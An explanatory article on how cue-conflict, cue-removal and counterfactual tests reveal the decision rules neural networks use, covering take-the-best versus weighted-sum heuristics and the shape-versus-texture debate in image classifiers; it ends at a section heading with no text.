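# Cue-conflict and counterfactual tests of the heuristics neural networks use

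## How behaviour can reveal a decision rule

Cue-conflict and counterfactual tests are experiments that show which properties of an input determine a neural network's answer. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs match the right answers often enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and a high score does not show what it is. A network that labels photographs of cats correctly may use the animal's outline or the texture of its fur, and both give the same label on almost any ordinary photograph. To find out which property the network uses, researchers build images or sentences in which two properties point to different answers, remove one property and measure how far performance falls, or change one detail of a real example and check whether the output changes.

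Inferring a rule from behaviour is an identification problem because several rules can fit the same answers. Psychologists have the same problem with people. In 2006 a team proposed the priority heuristic, a simple rule for how people choose between gambles, after testing it against established models. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, point out that the heuristic and one of its rivals, cumulative prospect theory, predicted the same choice on 89% of the problems in that test. When later researchers added more problems on which the two predictions differed, the heuristic's performance dropped sharply.

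### Cues and three rules for using them

A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the right answer. The standard example comes from *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996), which studied how someone might judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top league. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a team was the larger in 87% of the pairs where only one city had a team. This percentage is the cue's validity, R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right answer and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities or neither have a team are excluded, because the cue does not discriminate between the two cities. The football cue discriminates in about 30% of pairs.

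A decision rule is the mapping from cues to answers that a person or network applies. A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the relevant information and works in most, but not all, cases. Three rules are enough to show how we can use behaviour to tell one rule from another.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes take-the-best as a rule that compares two options on one cue at a time, starting with the most valid. If only one option has the cue, that option is chosen. Otherwise the comparison moves to the next most valid cue, and the choice is a guess if the cues run out. The full version first checks whether the person has heard of both options, but that step does not matter here. The rule is noncompensatory, meaning that no combination of less valid cues can overturn the first one that discriminates. Gigerenzer and Goldstein contrasted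 it with neural networks, which they took to be compensatory, with strength on some cues making up for weakness on others. Whether a particular trained network trades cues off in that way can be tested.

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. It uses every cue but gives them all equal weight, regardless of their validity.

The weighted-additive rule multiplies every cue by a weight and picks the option with the higher sum. The natural weight is the cue's validity, but Jekel and colleagues first subtract .5, because a cue with a validity of .5 is no better than chance and should have no weight. Without this correction, any two cues that beat chance would together outweigh a single perfect cue, because their validities add up to more than 1. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) instead defines validity as (R − W)/(R + W), which is exactly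 twice the chance-corrected weight and therefore leads to the same choices.

### An example with three cues

Suppose that three yes-or-no cues have validities of .80, .70 and .65, and therefore chance-corrected weights of .30, .20 and .15. The table shows which option each of the three rules selects in three comparisons between options X and Y, with the sums or counts for X and Y in brackets.

| Comparison | Take-the-best | Weighted-additive | Tallying |
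|---|---|---|---|
| X has cues 1 and 2, Y has cue 3 | X | X (.50 to .15) | X (2 to 1) |
| X has cue 1, Y has cues 2 and 3 | X | Y (.30 to .35) | Y (1 to 2) |
| X has cue 1, Y has cue 2 | X | X (.30 to .20) | guess (1 to 1) |

When X has two cues and Y has only the weakest, all three rules pick X, so the choice doesn't reveal which rule someone is using. A diagnostic item is an input on which candidate rules give different answers. If X has cue 1 and Y has cues 2 and 3, take-the-best picks X and the other two rules pick Y. If Y has only cue 2, take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule pick X, but tallying produces a tie and leaves the person to guess. These two items together separate the three rules, because someone who picks X both times behaves like take-the-best, someone who picks Y and then X behaves like the weighted-additive rule, and someone who picks Y on the first and chooses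 inconsistently on the second behaves like tallying.

It takes many trials to see whether a person is wavering between the options. People also make slips. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) models these as a fixed probability, below one half, that the answer flips to the other option. If that probability is 10%, a person who uses take-the-best will pick X about nine times in ten on the comparison of cue 1 with cue 2. A guesser has only about a 1% chance of picking X at least nine times in ten trials. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has to be tested on many different inputs of the same kind instead of on repetitions of one input.

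Diagnostic items are rare even with only three yes-or-no cues. There are 13 distinct kinds of comparison in which at least one cue discriminates, if swapping X and Y does not count as a difference. The three rules agree on nine of them. On three more, tallying produces a tie, so the choice is a guess. Take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule give different answers on only one, in which cue 1 favours one option and cues 2 and 3 favour the other.

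Accuracy also does little to distinguish the two rules on that one comparison. If the cues err independently of one another and neither option starts out more likely, Y is the right answer about 52% of the time. Take-the-best would then score about 48% and the weighted-additive rule about 52%, even though they always give opposite answers. An experimenter can tell the rules apart immediately by recording which option was chosen, but if only right and wrong answers are recorded, both rules appear to perform near chance.

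Real data show the same overlap. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted a weighted sum to each of 51 natural datasets, on subjects from biology to sports, and compared it with a lexicographic rule, which checks the same cues from the largest weight to the smallest and stops at the first that discriminates. Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule that orders its cues by validity. When every cue was reduced to a yes-or-no value, the size of the weights made no difference in an average of 51% of pairs of options, because either no cue favoured the losing option or the two options tied on every cue that counted. The two rules made the same decision on an average of 93% of pairs, and in the median dataset the lexicographic rule reached 99.6% of the accuracy of the weighted sum. Agreement fell to 83% when cues kept their original numerical values. These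 percentages come from tables of facts about things like houses and cities, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for photographs or sentences, but they show that an ordinary test set can reveal little about the rule behind the answers.

Choosing diagnostic items makes it easier to identify a decision-maker's strategy. Jekel and colleagues simulated decision-makers who each followed one of five known strategies, then tried to recover the strategy from the choices alone. They succeeded 76.1% of the time with diagnostic items and 41.6% of the time with random ones. However, as they also discuss, diagnostic items may be unlike the problems people normally meet, and people may change their strategy to suit them. Similarly, an image that combines the outline of one animal with the skin of another is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so a network's answer to it may not reflect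 how the network handles ordinary images.

### Where choices cannot separate the rules

The example depends on the weights. If the validities are .90, .70 and .60 instead, the weights become .40, .20 and .10. When cue 1 favours X and cues 2 and 3 favour Y, the weighted-additive rule now gives X .40 and Y .30, so it picks X, as take-the-best does. This was the only comparison on which the two rules differed, and they still agree on the other twelve.

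This is a case of a general theorem by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, which Gigerenzer and colleagues set out. A weighted sum of yes-or-no cues performs exactly as take-the-best does if the weights fall in the same order as take-the-best checks its cues and each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first cue that discriminates adds its full weight to one option, and the later cues cannot outweigh it even if they all favour the other option, because their weights add up to less.

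Each weight, not only the largest, has to exceed the sum of the smaller ones. Checking the largest is enough with three decreasing weights, but not with four. One of the environments that Jekel and colleagues simulated has cue validities of .90, .63, .60 and .57, which give chance-corrected weights of .40, .13, .10 and .07. The first weight exceeds the sum of the rest (.30), but the second is smaller than the third and fourth together (.17). Take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule therefore choose different options when the options tie on cue 1 and cue 2 opposes cues 3 and 4.

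Weights this steep are not especially common. In Şimşek's datasets, an average of 17% of the fitted weighted sums met the condition, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did. Yet the two rules agreed on 93% of pairs. The theorem covers only the extreme case, in which the rules always agree, but rules that agree on most items are also hard to tell apart. Unless two rules are perfectly equivalent, some item will distinguish them, but such items may hardly ever appear unless someone looks for them.

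Where the equivalence does hold, observing more choices cannot distinguish take-the-best from the steep weighted sum, because both give the same answer for every set of cues. Take-the-best stops at the first cue that discriminates between the options, while the weighted sum reads every cue and adds up their weighted values. Distinguishing them requires evidence about these steps, such as a record of what a person looked up before deciding, or measurements inside the network.

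The theorem also assumes that each cue is either present or absent. With graded cues, a weighted sum may favour a large advantage on cue 2 over a small advantage on cue 1, however steep the weights. Plain take-the-best would still follow cue 1, so graded cues can help an experimenter distinguish the two rules. However, this test doesn't rule out every form of take-the-best. Peltola and colleagues describe a version that ignores differences below some threshold, and it also passes over a small advantage on cue 1.

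Networks pose a further problem because nobody knows in advance how they weight cues, or whether they use anything like a weighted sum. The weighted-additive rule with free weights is a very flexible hypothesis, since equal weights turn it into tallying and steep enough ones turn it into take-the-best. Choices on diagnostic items can refute take-the-best, but they cannot establish it against every rival. Suppose a network follows cue 1 when either cue 2 or cue 3 alone opposes it, but switches sides when both do. It cannot be using take-the-best with any order of cues, because an order that ranks cue 1 above each of the others also lets it beat both together. If the network instead follows cue 1 throughout, it could be using take-the-best, a steep weighted sum, or a rule that uses only cue 1. An item on which the options tie on cue 1 would distinguish the last rule from the other two.

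### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Much of the research on networks tries only to establish how much one cue matters, not to recover a whole rule. In doing so, researchers have often used the same name for three different quantities.

A system's cue preference is the cue that decides its answer when cues conflict. Cue reliance is how much performance on ordinary inputs falls when a cue is removed. Cue sensitivity is how well a system can answer from a cue, measured without comparison to other cues.

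The German cities show that a system can strongly prefer a cue but rely on it very little. The most valid cue in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's list is whether a city is the national capital, with a validity of 1.00. Someone who uses take-the-best will follow this cue however many others oppose it. Yet it discriminates in only 2% of pairs, so deleting it could change at most about 2% of the answers. Redundancy has a similar effect. If cues 1 and 2 always agree in ordinary data, a system that prefers cue 1 in every conflict may perform just as well without it by using cue 2. Conversely, performance can depend a good deal on a cue that loses every conflict if it is often the only one that discriminates.

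In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to a well-known line of work on image classifiers. They argue that a network may follow one cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient in the artificial image, not because it is more predictive. The network may also depend heavily on a cue that does not dominate in that image. They therefore suppress one kind of cue at a time and measure how much accuracy drops.

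Researchers usually measure a network's preference between shape and texture as shape bias, the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers on images where the two cues conflict. This ratio hides the network's sensitivity to each cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of such images and the texture answer on 2% has the same shape bias, .80, as one that gives them on 80% and 20%, although the first can hardly use either cue. Shape bias can also rise while a network gets worse at shape. If its shape answers fall from 40% to 30% and its texture answers from 40% to 10%, its shape bias rises from .50 to .75.

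Preference, reliance and sensitivity each need a different kind of test. Inputs with conflicting cues measure preference. So do challenge sets, in which a named heuristic gives the wrong answer on a known subset of the items. Removing or scrambling a cue in otherwise ordinary inputs measures reliance. Inputs that contain one clear cue and little else measure sensitivity.

Counterfactual edits, which change one property of a real example and hold the rest fixed, do not fit neatly under any of the three. If an edit changes the answer, the edited cue made the difference in that example, but the network may still use the cue if the answer stays the same. For example, if the weights are again .30, .20 and .15, and X has cues 1 and 2 while Y has none, giving Y cue 3 raises its weighted-additive score to .15. The rule still chooses X, which scores .50, even though it includes cue 3 at its full weight.

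## Images whose shape and texture point to different classes

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. They made pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse an image by passing small filters across it. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while the networks usually classified them by texture.

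### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. These were typically close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and often crowds of the same object, such as many bottles side by side, for man-made objects. They kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Without this check, a network might fail to choose the texture's class for a cue-conflict image because it could not recognise the texture even on its own.

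They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a neural network's internal responses to it match those to the object photograph in layout and those to the texture image in the statistics of which features occur together. Out of 7,680 possible combinations, they made five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images. In 80 of these, both cues belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

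Ten people classified the images. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix says 200), then a patch of visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture.

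The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories, then calculated each network's shape bias. This ratio excludes answers in the other 14 categories, so random guessing would score about 50%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks had also recognised plain silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing because the whole image is unfamiliar. The conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by staying closer to the statistics of natural images.

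Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used a simpler construction. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the texture of something else, so that the texture stopped at the object's edge. VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class on 23 images and a lower one on 17. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. As one possible explanation, Baker and colleagues suggest that texture is a less valid cue for man-made objects, because a sofa can have any pattern while a leopard's fur is always much the same.

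In their data, whether VGG-19 has a slight bias toward shape or toward texture also depends on the scoring method. Its first choice among all 1,000 classes was the shape's class for 5 images and the texture's class for 4. For the other 31 it was neither; for example, an airplane with the texture of an otter was classified as "hatchet". The shape bias is 5/9, or 56%, when calculated from first choices, and 17/40, or 43%, when calculated from the comparison of probabilities.

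A network that classifies an image by shape may not be using the shape of the whole object. In a later experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features of their contours. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty recognizing the objects and the networks failed.

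### Where the preference comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference for texture came from the training images, so they built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet that replaces each photograph's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class, but the overall shape mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers made the training and test images with different style-transfer methods, which makes it less likely that the network had merely adapted to the quirks of one method.

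They also showed that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning shape, so ordinary training does little to encourage it. They used a type of network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain an object's outline. It still placed the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet instead, it scored only 10.0% on the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

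In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that less artificial changes to training have a similar effect. They first trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, which shows that CNNs can learn to classify by shape.

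They then studied data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly altering training images to make them more varied. One common alteration crops the photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges that part. This often destroys an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also raised it, and combining these changes raised it further, as this table of ResNet-50 results shows. The last column is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

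| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with larger crops | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with stronger alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the networks got better at using shape on these images, not just worse at using texture. However, their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points. In every row, about 40% of the conflict images received neither the shape nor the texture answer.

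Hermann and colleagues also checked whether networks biased toward texture still contain information about shape. They froze two ImageNet-trained networks and trained simple classifiers to name the shape or the texture of a conflict image from the network's internal activity. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers named the right shape 77.9% of the time and the right texture 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. For ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers closest to the output. A texture answer therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks information about the shape, although the classifiers' success doesn't prove that the network uses that information.

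### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of these results concern CNNs from 2012 to 2016. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage. Transformers trained only on ImageNet can still rely more on texture than on shape. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, CMT-B, which combines convolutions with a transformer, had a shape bias of only about 30% on the original conflict images. Learning from captions seems to make a larger difference. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape bias of about 60% for a large transformer version of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions.

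Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. When they asked each model which of the 16 categories best described a conflict image, shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Among the models they could test both ways, shape bias averaged 61.6% on this question and 63.9% when the models wrote a short caption instead. These models therefore follow shape more often than texture, but much less consistently than the people in the original experiment. The models date from about 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures may not hold for current models.

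They also argue that adding language makes a model rely more on shape than its image network does alone, but their own comparison gives this only limited support. Of the eleven vision-language models they compared with the image networks inside them, two had a significantly higher shape bias, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. The gap between vision-language models and older CNNs may come more from how the image network learned than from the language model attached to it.

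Prompts can shift a vision-language model's preference between shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image", and had another language model write prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. Prompts alone moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the models gave one of the two correct answers. Pushing the models towards texture often worked better than pushing them towards shape. Shape bias therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording, so a score from a single prompt doesn't measure a model's general preference.

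### Objections to the images

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, whereas a real elephant's skin covers only the elephant. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) argue that texturing the background overstates texture and obscures shape. They gradually faded the background of the original conflict images to white. They also replaced the labelling task with one from research on children. Each trial had a reference image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture, and the researchers recorded whether the network's internal activity for the second or the third was more similar to its activity for the reference.

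With the full background, ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time. On a white background, it slightly preferred shape, while the vision transformers chose shape 70–80% of the time. A control with the original labelling task gave a very similar pattern, so the background matters under either procedure. Geirhos and colleagues had found a hint of this in their own control experiment, where the networks preferred texture less strongly on textured silhouettes.

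An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong preference for shape on the similarity task. The shape match had exactly the same outline in the same place, so some of the preference could come from overlapping pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, all models still chose shape more than half the time, so overlap alone does not explain the preference. The task is still a weak test of recognition, because finding two copies of one outline similar is easier than recognising that two different cats are both cats.

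The response screen may also have encouraged the human participants to match shapes. They answered by clicking icons, which presumably convey a category's outline better than its texture, while the networks had no such screen. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore shape and answer by texture, and these people still gave mostly shape answers. However, they clicked the same icons, so this control doesn't rule out the icons' influence. Replacing the icons with written labels or small patches of texture would show how much difference the icons make.

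A more serious difficulty is that the two cues are not equally easy to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues told one group of people to go by texture, and when Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the group's answers, they found that it had named the right texture only 14.2% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues took the group's results as evidence that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape, but another explanation is that many of the textures were unrecognisable.

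Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was .73 for shape and .29 for texture, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the human result. Suppose someone recognises 78% of shapes and 42% of textures, independently of each other, and has no preference between them. If they give whichever answer they recognise and choose at random when they recognise both, their shape bias will be about 71%, not 50%. With the lower figure of 14.2% for textures, it would be about 89%. The 89% is probably too high, because these participants may have recognised some textures but been unable to hold back the shape answer. Still,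 part of people's 95.9% shape bias could reflect textures they couldn't identify.

The average also hides large differences between pairings. In *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) tested two macaques on the original conflict images. The monkeys recognised shapes 80–89% of the time when the texture agreed, but their accuracy varied across conflicting pairings and was only 14% for an elephant shape with the texture of chairs. This suggests that the strength of the cues matters, and that primate vision favours shape less consistently than the human figure implies.

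Finally, style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly. A texture made of many small bottles still contains bottle outlines. Kim and colleagues found that, across classes, networks' performance on the supposed shape cue correlated with their performance on edge drawings but not with their performance on silhouettes. The "shape" in a conflict image may therefore consist largely of local edges. Style transfer also relies on features from an ImageNet-trained CNN, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so the test images are not independent of the kind of network being tested.

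### Objections to the score

The original scoring uses only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. Suppose a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbit is not one of the 16, so the test records the answer as "cat", which counts as a shape answer if the image has a cat's outline. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs gave the shape answer 20% of the time and the texture answer 30% of the time under the restricted scoring. When all classes were available, these figures fell to 4% and 21%.

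Restricting the labels to 16 categories changes shape bias much more in some networks than in others. ResNet-50's shape bias is 22% with the 16 categories and just under 20% with all labels. A network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, scored 74% with the restricted labels and 90% with all of them.

Because the ratio ignores how often a network recognises either cue, damage to a network can also look like a growing preference for shape. Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. As the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, their shape bias on the conflict images rose. The way the ratio is calculated may explain most of this rise, since a network that starts with a shape bias of 22% and degrades until it is guessing will move towards 50% without learning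 anything about shape.

### Testing each cue in its own image

To address these problems, Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. People recognise ten of its 20 categories mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape categories, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

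These images are much easier to recognise, as the table shows. The last row gives the average for ImageNet-trained CNNs when all labels are available.

| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (kappa) | .73 | .29 | .98 | .80 |
| Human accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| CNN accuracy | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

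The comparison is not entirely even, because people who saw the old images had to name two cues in each, while those who saw the new images had to name only one. The categories also differ, and the researchers chose the new categories for their distinctive shape or texture.

The new score measures sensitivity to each cue separately. For every image, it takes the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes and computes 1 divided by that position. Shape sensitivity is the average over the N shape images:

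Shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image i. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth on three images, sensitivity is (1 + .5 + .25)/3, or .58. Accuracy would be .33, because it counts second place and hundredth place as equally wrong. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. Kim and colleagues then define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

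This test changes several conclusions. The standard ResNet-50 appears balanced, with a sensitivity of .56 for shape and .57 for texture, but on the conflict images 78% of its correct answers match the texture. Adversarial training sharply raises shape bias on the conflict images but has no significant effect on shape preference in the new test. The network that scored 74% on the conflict images has a shape sensitivity of only .43, lower than the standard network's. Lower numerical precision reduces sensitivity to both cues, which is more consistent with the fall in accuracy than a shift towards shape.

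The new test also resolves a dispute about whether preferring shape makes a network more accurate. On the conflict images, the more accurate networks tend to prefer texture when researchers train one architecture in different ways, but shape when they compare architectures trained in the same way. In the new test, shape preference goes with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the differently trained ResNet-50s, higher accuracy goes with greater sensitivity to shape and to texture, so the best networks seem to use both cues well.

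Some of the evidence for the new test is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues judge a test partly by whether it confirms that certain training methods increase shape preference. They fault the conflict images because three networks trained to favour shape did not differ significantly from the standard network. But those three had shape biases of 23%, 31% and 37%, all above the standard network's 22%, and three networks are very few for a significance test. The new test's results also depend on the choice of categories. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training had a significant effect, but none of the four kinds of training they expected to favour shape did.

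The new test's most important limitation is that none of its images contains a conflict. Each shows either a shape or a texture, and the shape images and texture images come from different categories. The test therefore measures sensitivity to each cue, and its "shape preference" is a ratio of the two sensitivities. Kim and colleagues maintain that the test still captures preference, and does so more precisely, because it shows what a network can use when each cue appears in pure form. But a network could recognise both cues equally well alone and still follow texture whenever they conflict. ResNet-50 may be close to this, in which case the balanced score from the new test and the texture preference found by the old one are both correct.

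### What remains of the claim about texture

The original observation holds up as a claim about which cue networks prefer under particular conditions. When texture covers the whole image and conflicts with shape, CNNs trained in the standard way on ImageNet give the texture answer more often than the shape answer on average. This is still true when all 1,000 labels are available, although most of their answers then match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in a network trained on Open Images, another photograph dataset. The effect of training also appears in the new test, where a ResNet-50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet has a shape sensitivity of .73, up from .56.

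People and networks still differ when the images are more realistic. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a conference abstract by Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), reports tests with 120,000 images of three-dimensional objects with the wrong texture. Shading and shadows reduced the networks' bias towards texture, but people were still much better than any of the networks at naming the objects by shape. These cues helped people mainly when objects were shown from unusual angles, but helped networks most when the angles were typical. The researchers take this to mean that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

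Whether neural networks favour shape or texture varies with training, background and prompt, and many vision-language models favour shape. The evidence therefore does not support the broader claim that neural networks recognise objects by texture and not by shape. Conflict images also do not measure how much networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs, so Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead.

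## Tests that remove or rearrange one cue

A network can classify conflict images by texture without needing texture to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose a network looking at a photograph of a cat gives "cat" two points for the fur and one for the outline, and gives no other category more than half a point. If an experimenter smooths the fur away, "cat" still wins with one point. If the experimenter replaces the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by two points to one.

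Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues in ordinary images, which let them directly measure how much networks rely on each cue. They could also include colour, which tests of shape against texture leave out, and test networks on medical and satellite images.

### How to suppress shape, texture or colour

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape with patch shuffle, which cuts an image into a grid of squares and shuffles them at random. In their 224-pixel-wide images, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these breaks up the object's outline but leaves many of its parts intact, which the researchers call suppressing global shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts as well, which they call suppressing local shape.

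To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. The filter smooths fur or bark but mostly preserves strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the images to greyscale.

They checked the shape and texture operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures of fine detail for texture, and two measures of how well edges and changes in brightness matched the original for shape. An unaltered image scores 1 on all four. On average, the bilateral filter lowered the texture score to .52 and the shape score to .80. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour, was less selective, lowering texture to .35 and shape to .66. Patch shuffle with a 6 × 6 grid lowered the shape score to .18 and left the texture score at 1.00.

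Shuffling may have changed the texture despite that perfect score, because the formulas cap the texture measures at 1 and so miss any fine detail that the cuts between squares add to the image. Shuffling also reduced the shape measures by much more than the filter reduced the texture measures, which makes it hard to compare the resulting losses in accuracy.

### Accuracy without each cue

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 50 images from each of 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each image, so four people saw each version. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. Participants then chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". The original conflict experiment used icons instead of written names, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

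The table shows accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one was trained for longer, with more varied alterations to its training images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
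| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, which seems inconsistent with the idea that it recognises objects mainly by fine surface patterns. Its accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers broke up local shape. They conclude that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. However, suppressing texture hurt this network slightly more than suppressing global shape did, so the conclusion depends on the 6 × 6 condition and on what that condition removes.

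Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. CLIP came closest to people in every condition except the one without colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. But EfficientNet and some other newer networks were as fragile as the standard ResNet-50 when local shape was removed.

The 16-category test probably understates how much networks rely on texture. The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and the categories are broad, so a network can often tell a dog from a car without recognising the breed. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. It mattered unusually little for classes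 such as corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which people would probably also recognise by their patterns.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial or satellite images. Because the datasets have different numbers of categories, they adjusted for guessing:

Retained accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

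With two equally likely categories, for example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% has kept (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or half, of its accuracy above chance. Dividing 70 by 90 without subtracting chance would give 78%.

Networks for medical images generally depended more on colour than those for everyday photographs, except on chest X-rays, which are grey. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture and also used colour. Both kinds depended less on local shape than networks for everyday photographs did. This makes sense if networks learn whichever cues are valid in their training data. In satellite images, for example, fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

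The cues a network relies on also depend on its earlier training, not only on the task it performs. Suppressing texture or colour in satellite images did less damage when the network had already been trained on ImageNet, by up to 20% in some cases.

### Unfamiliar images

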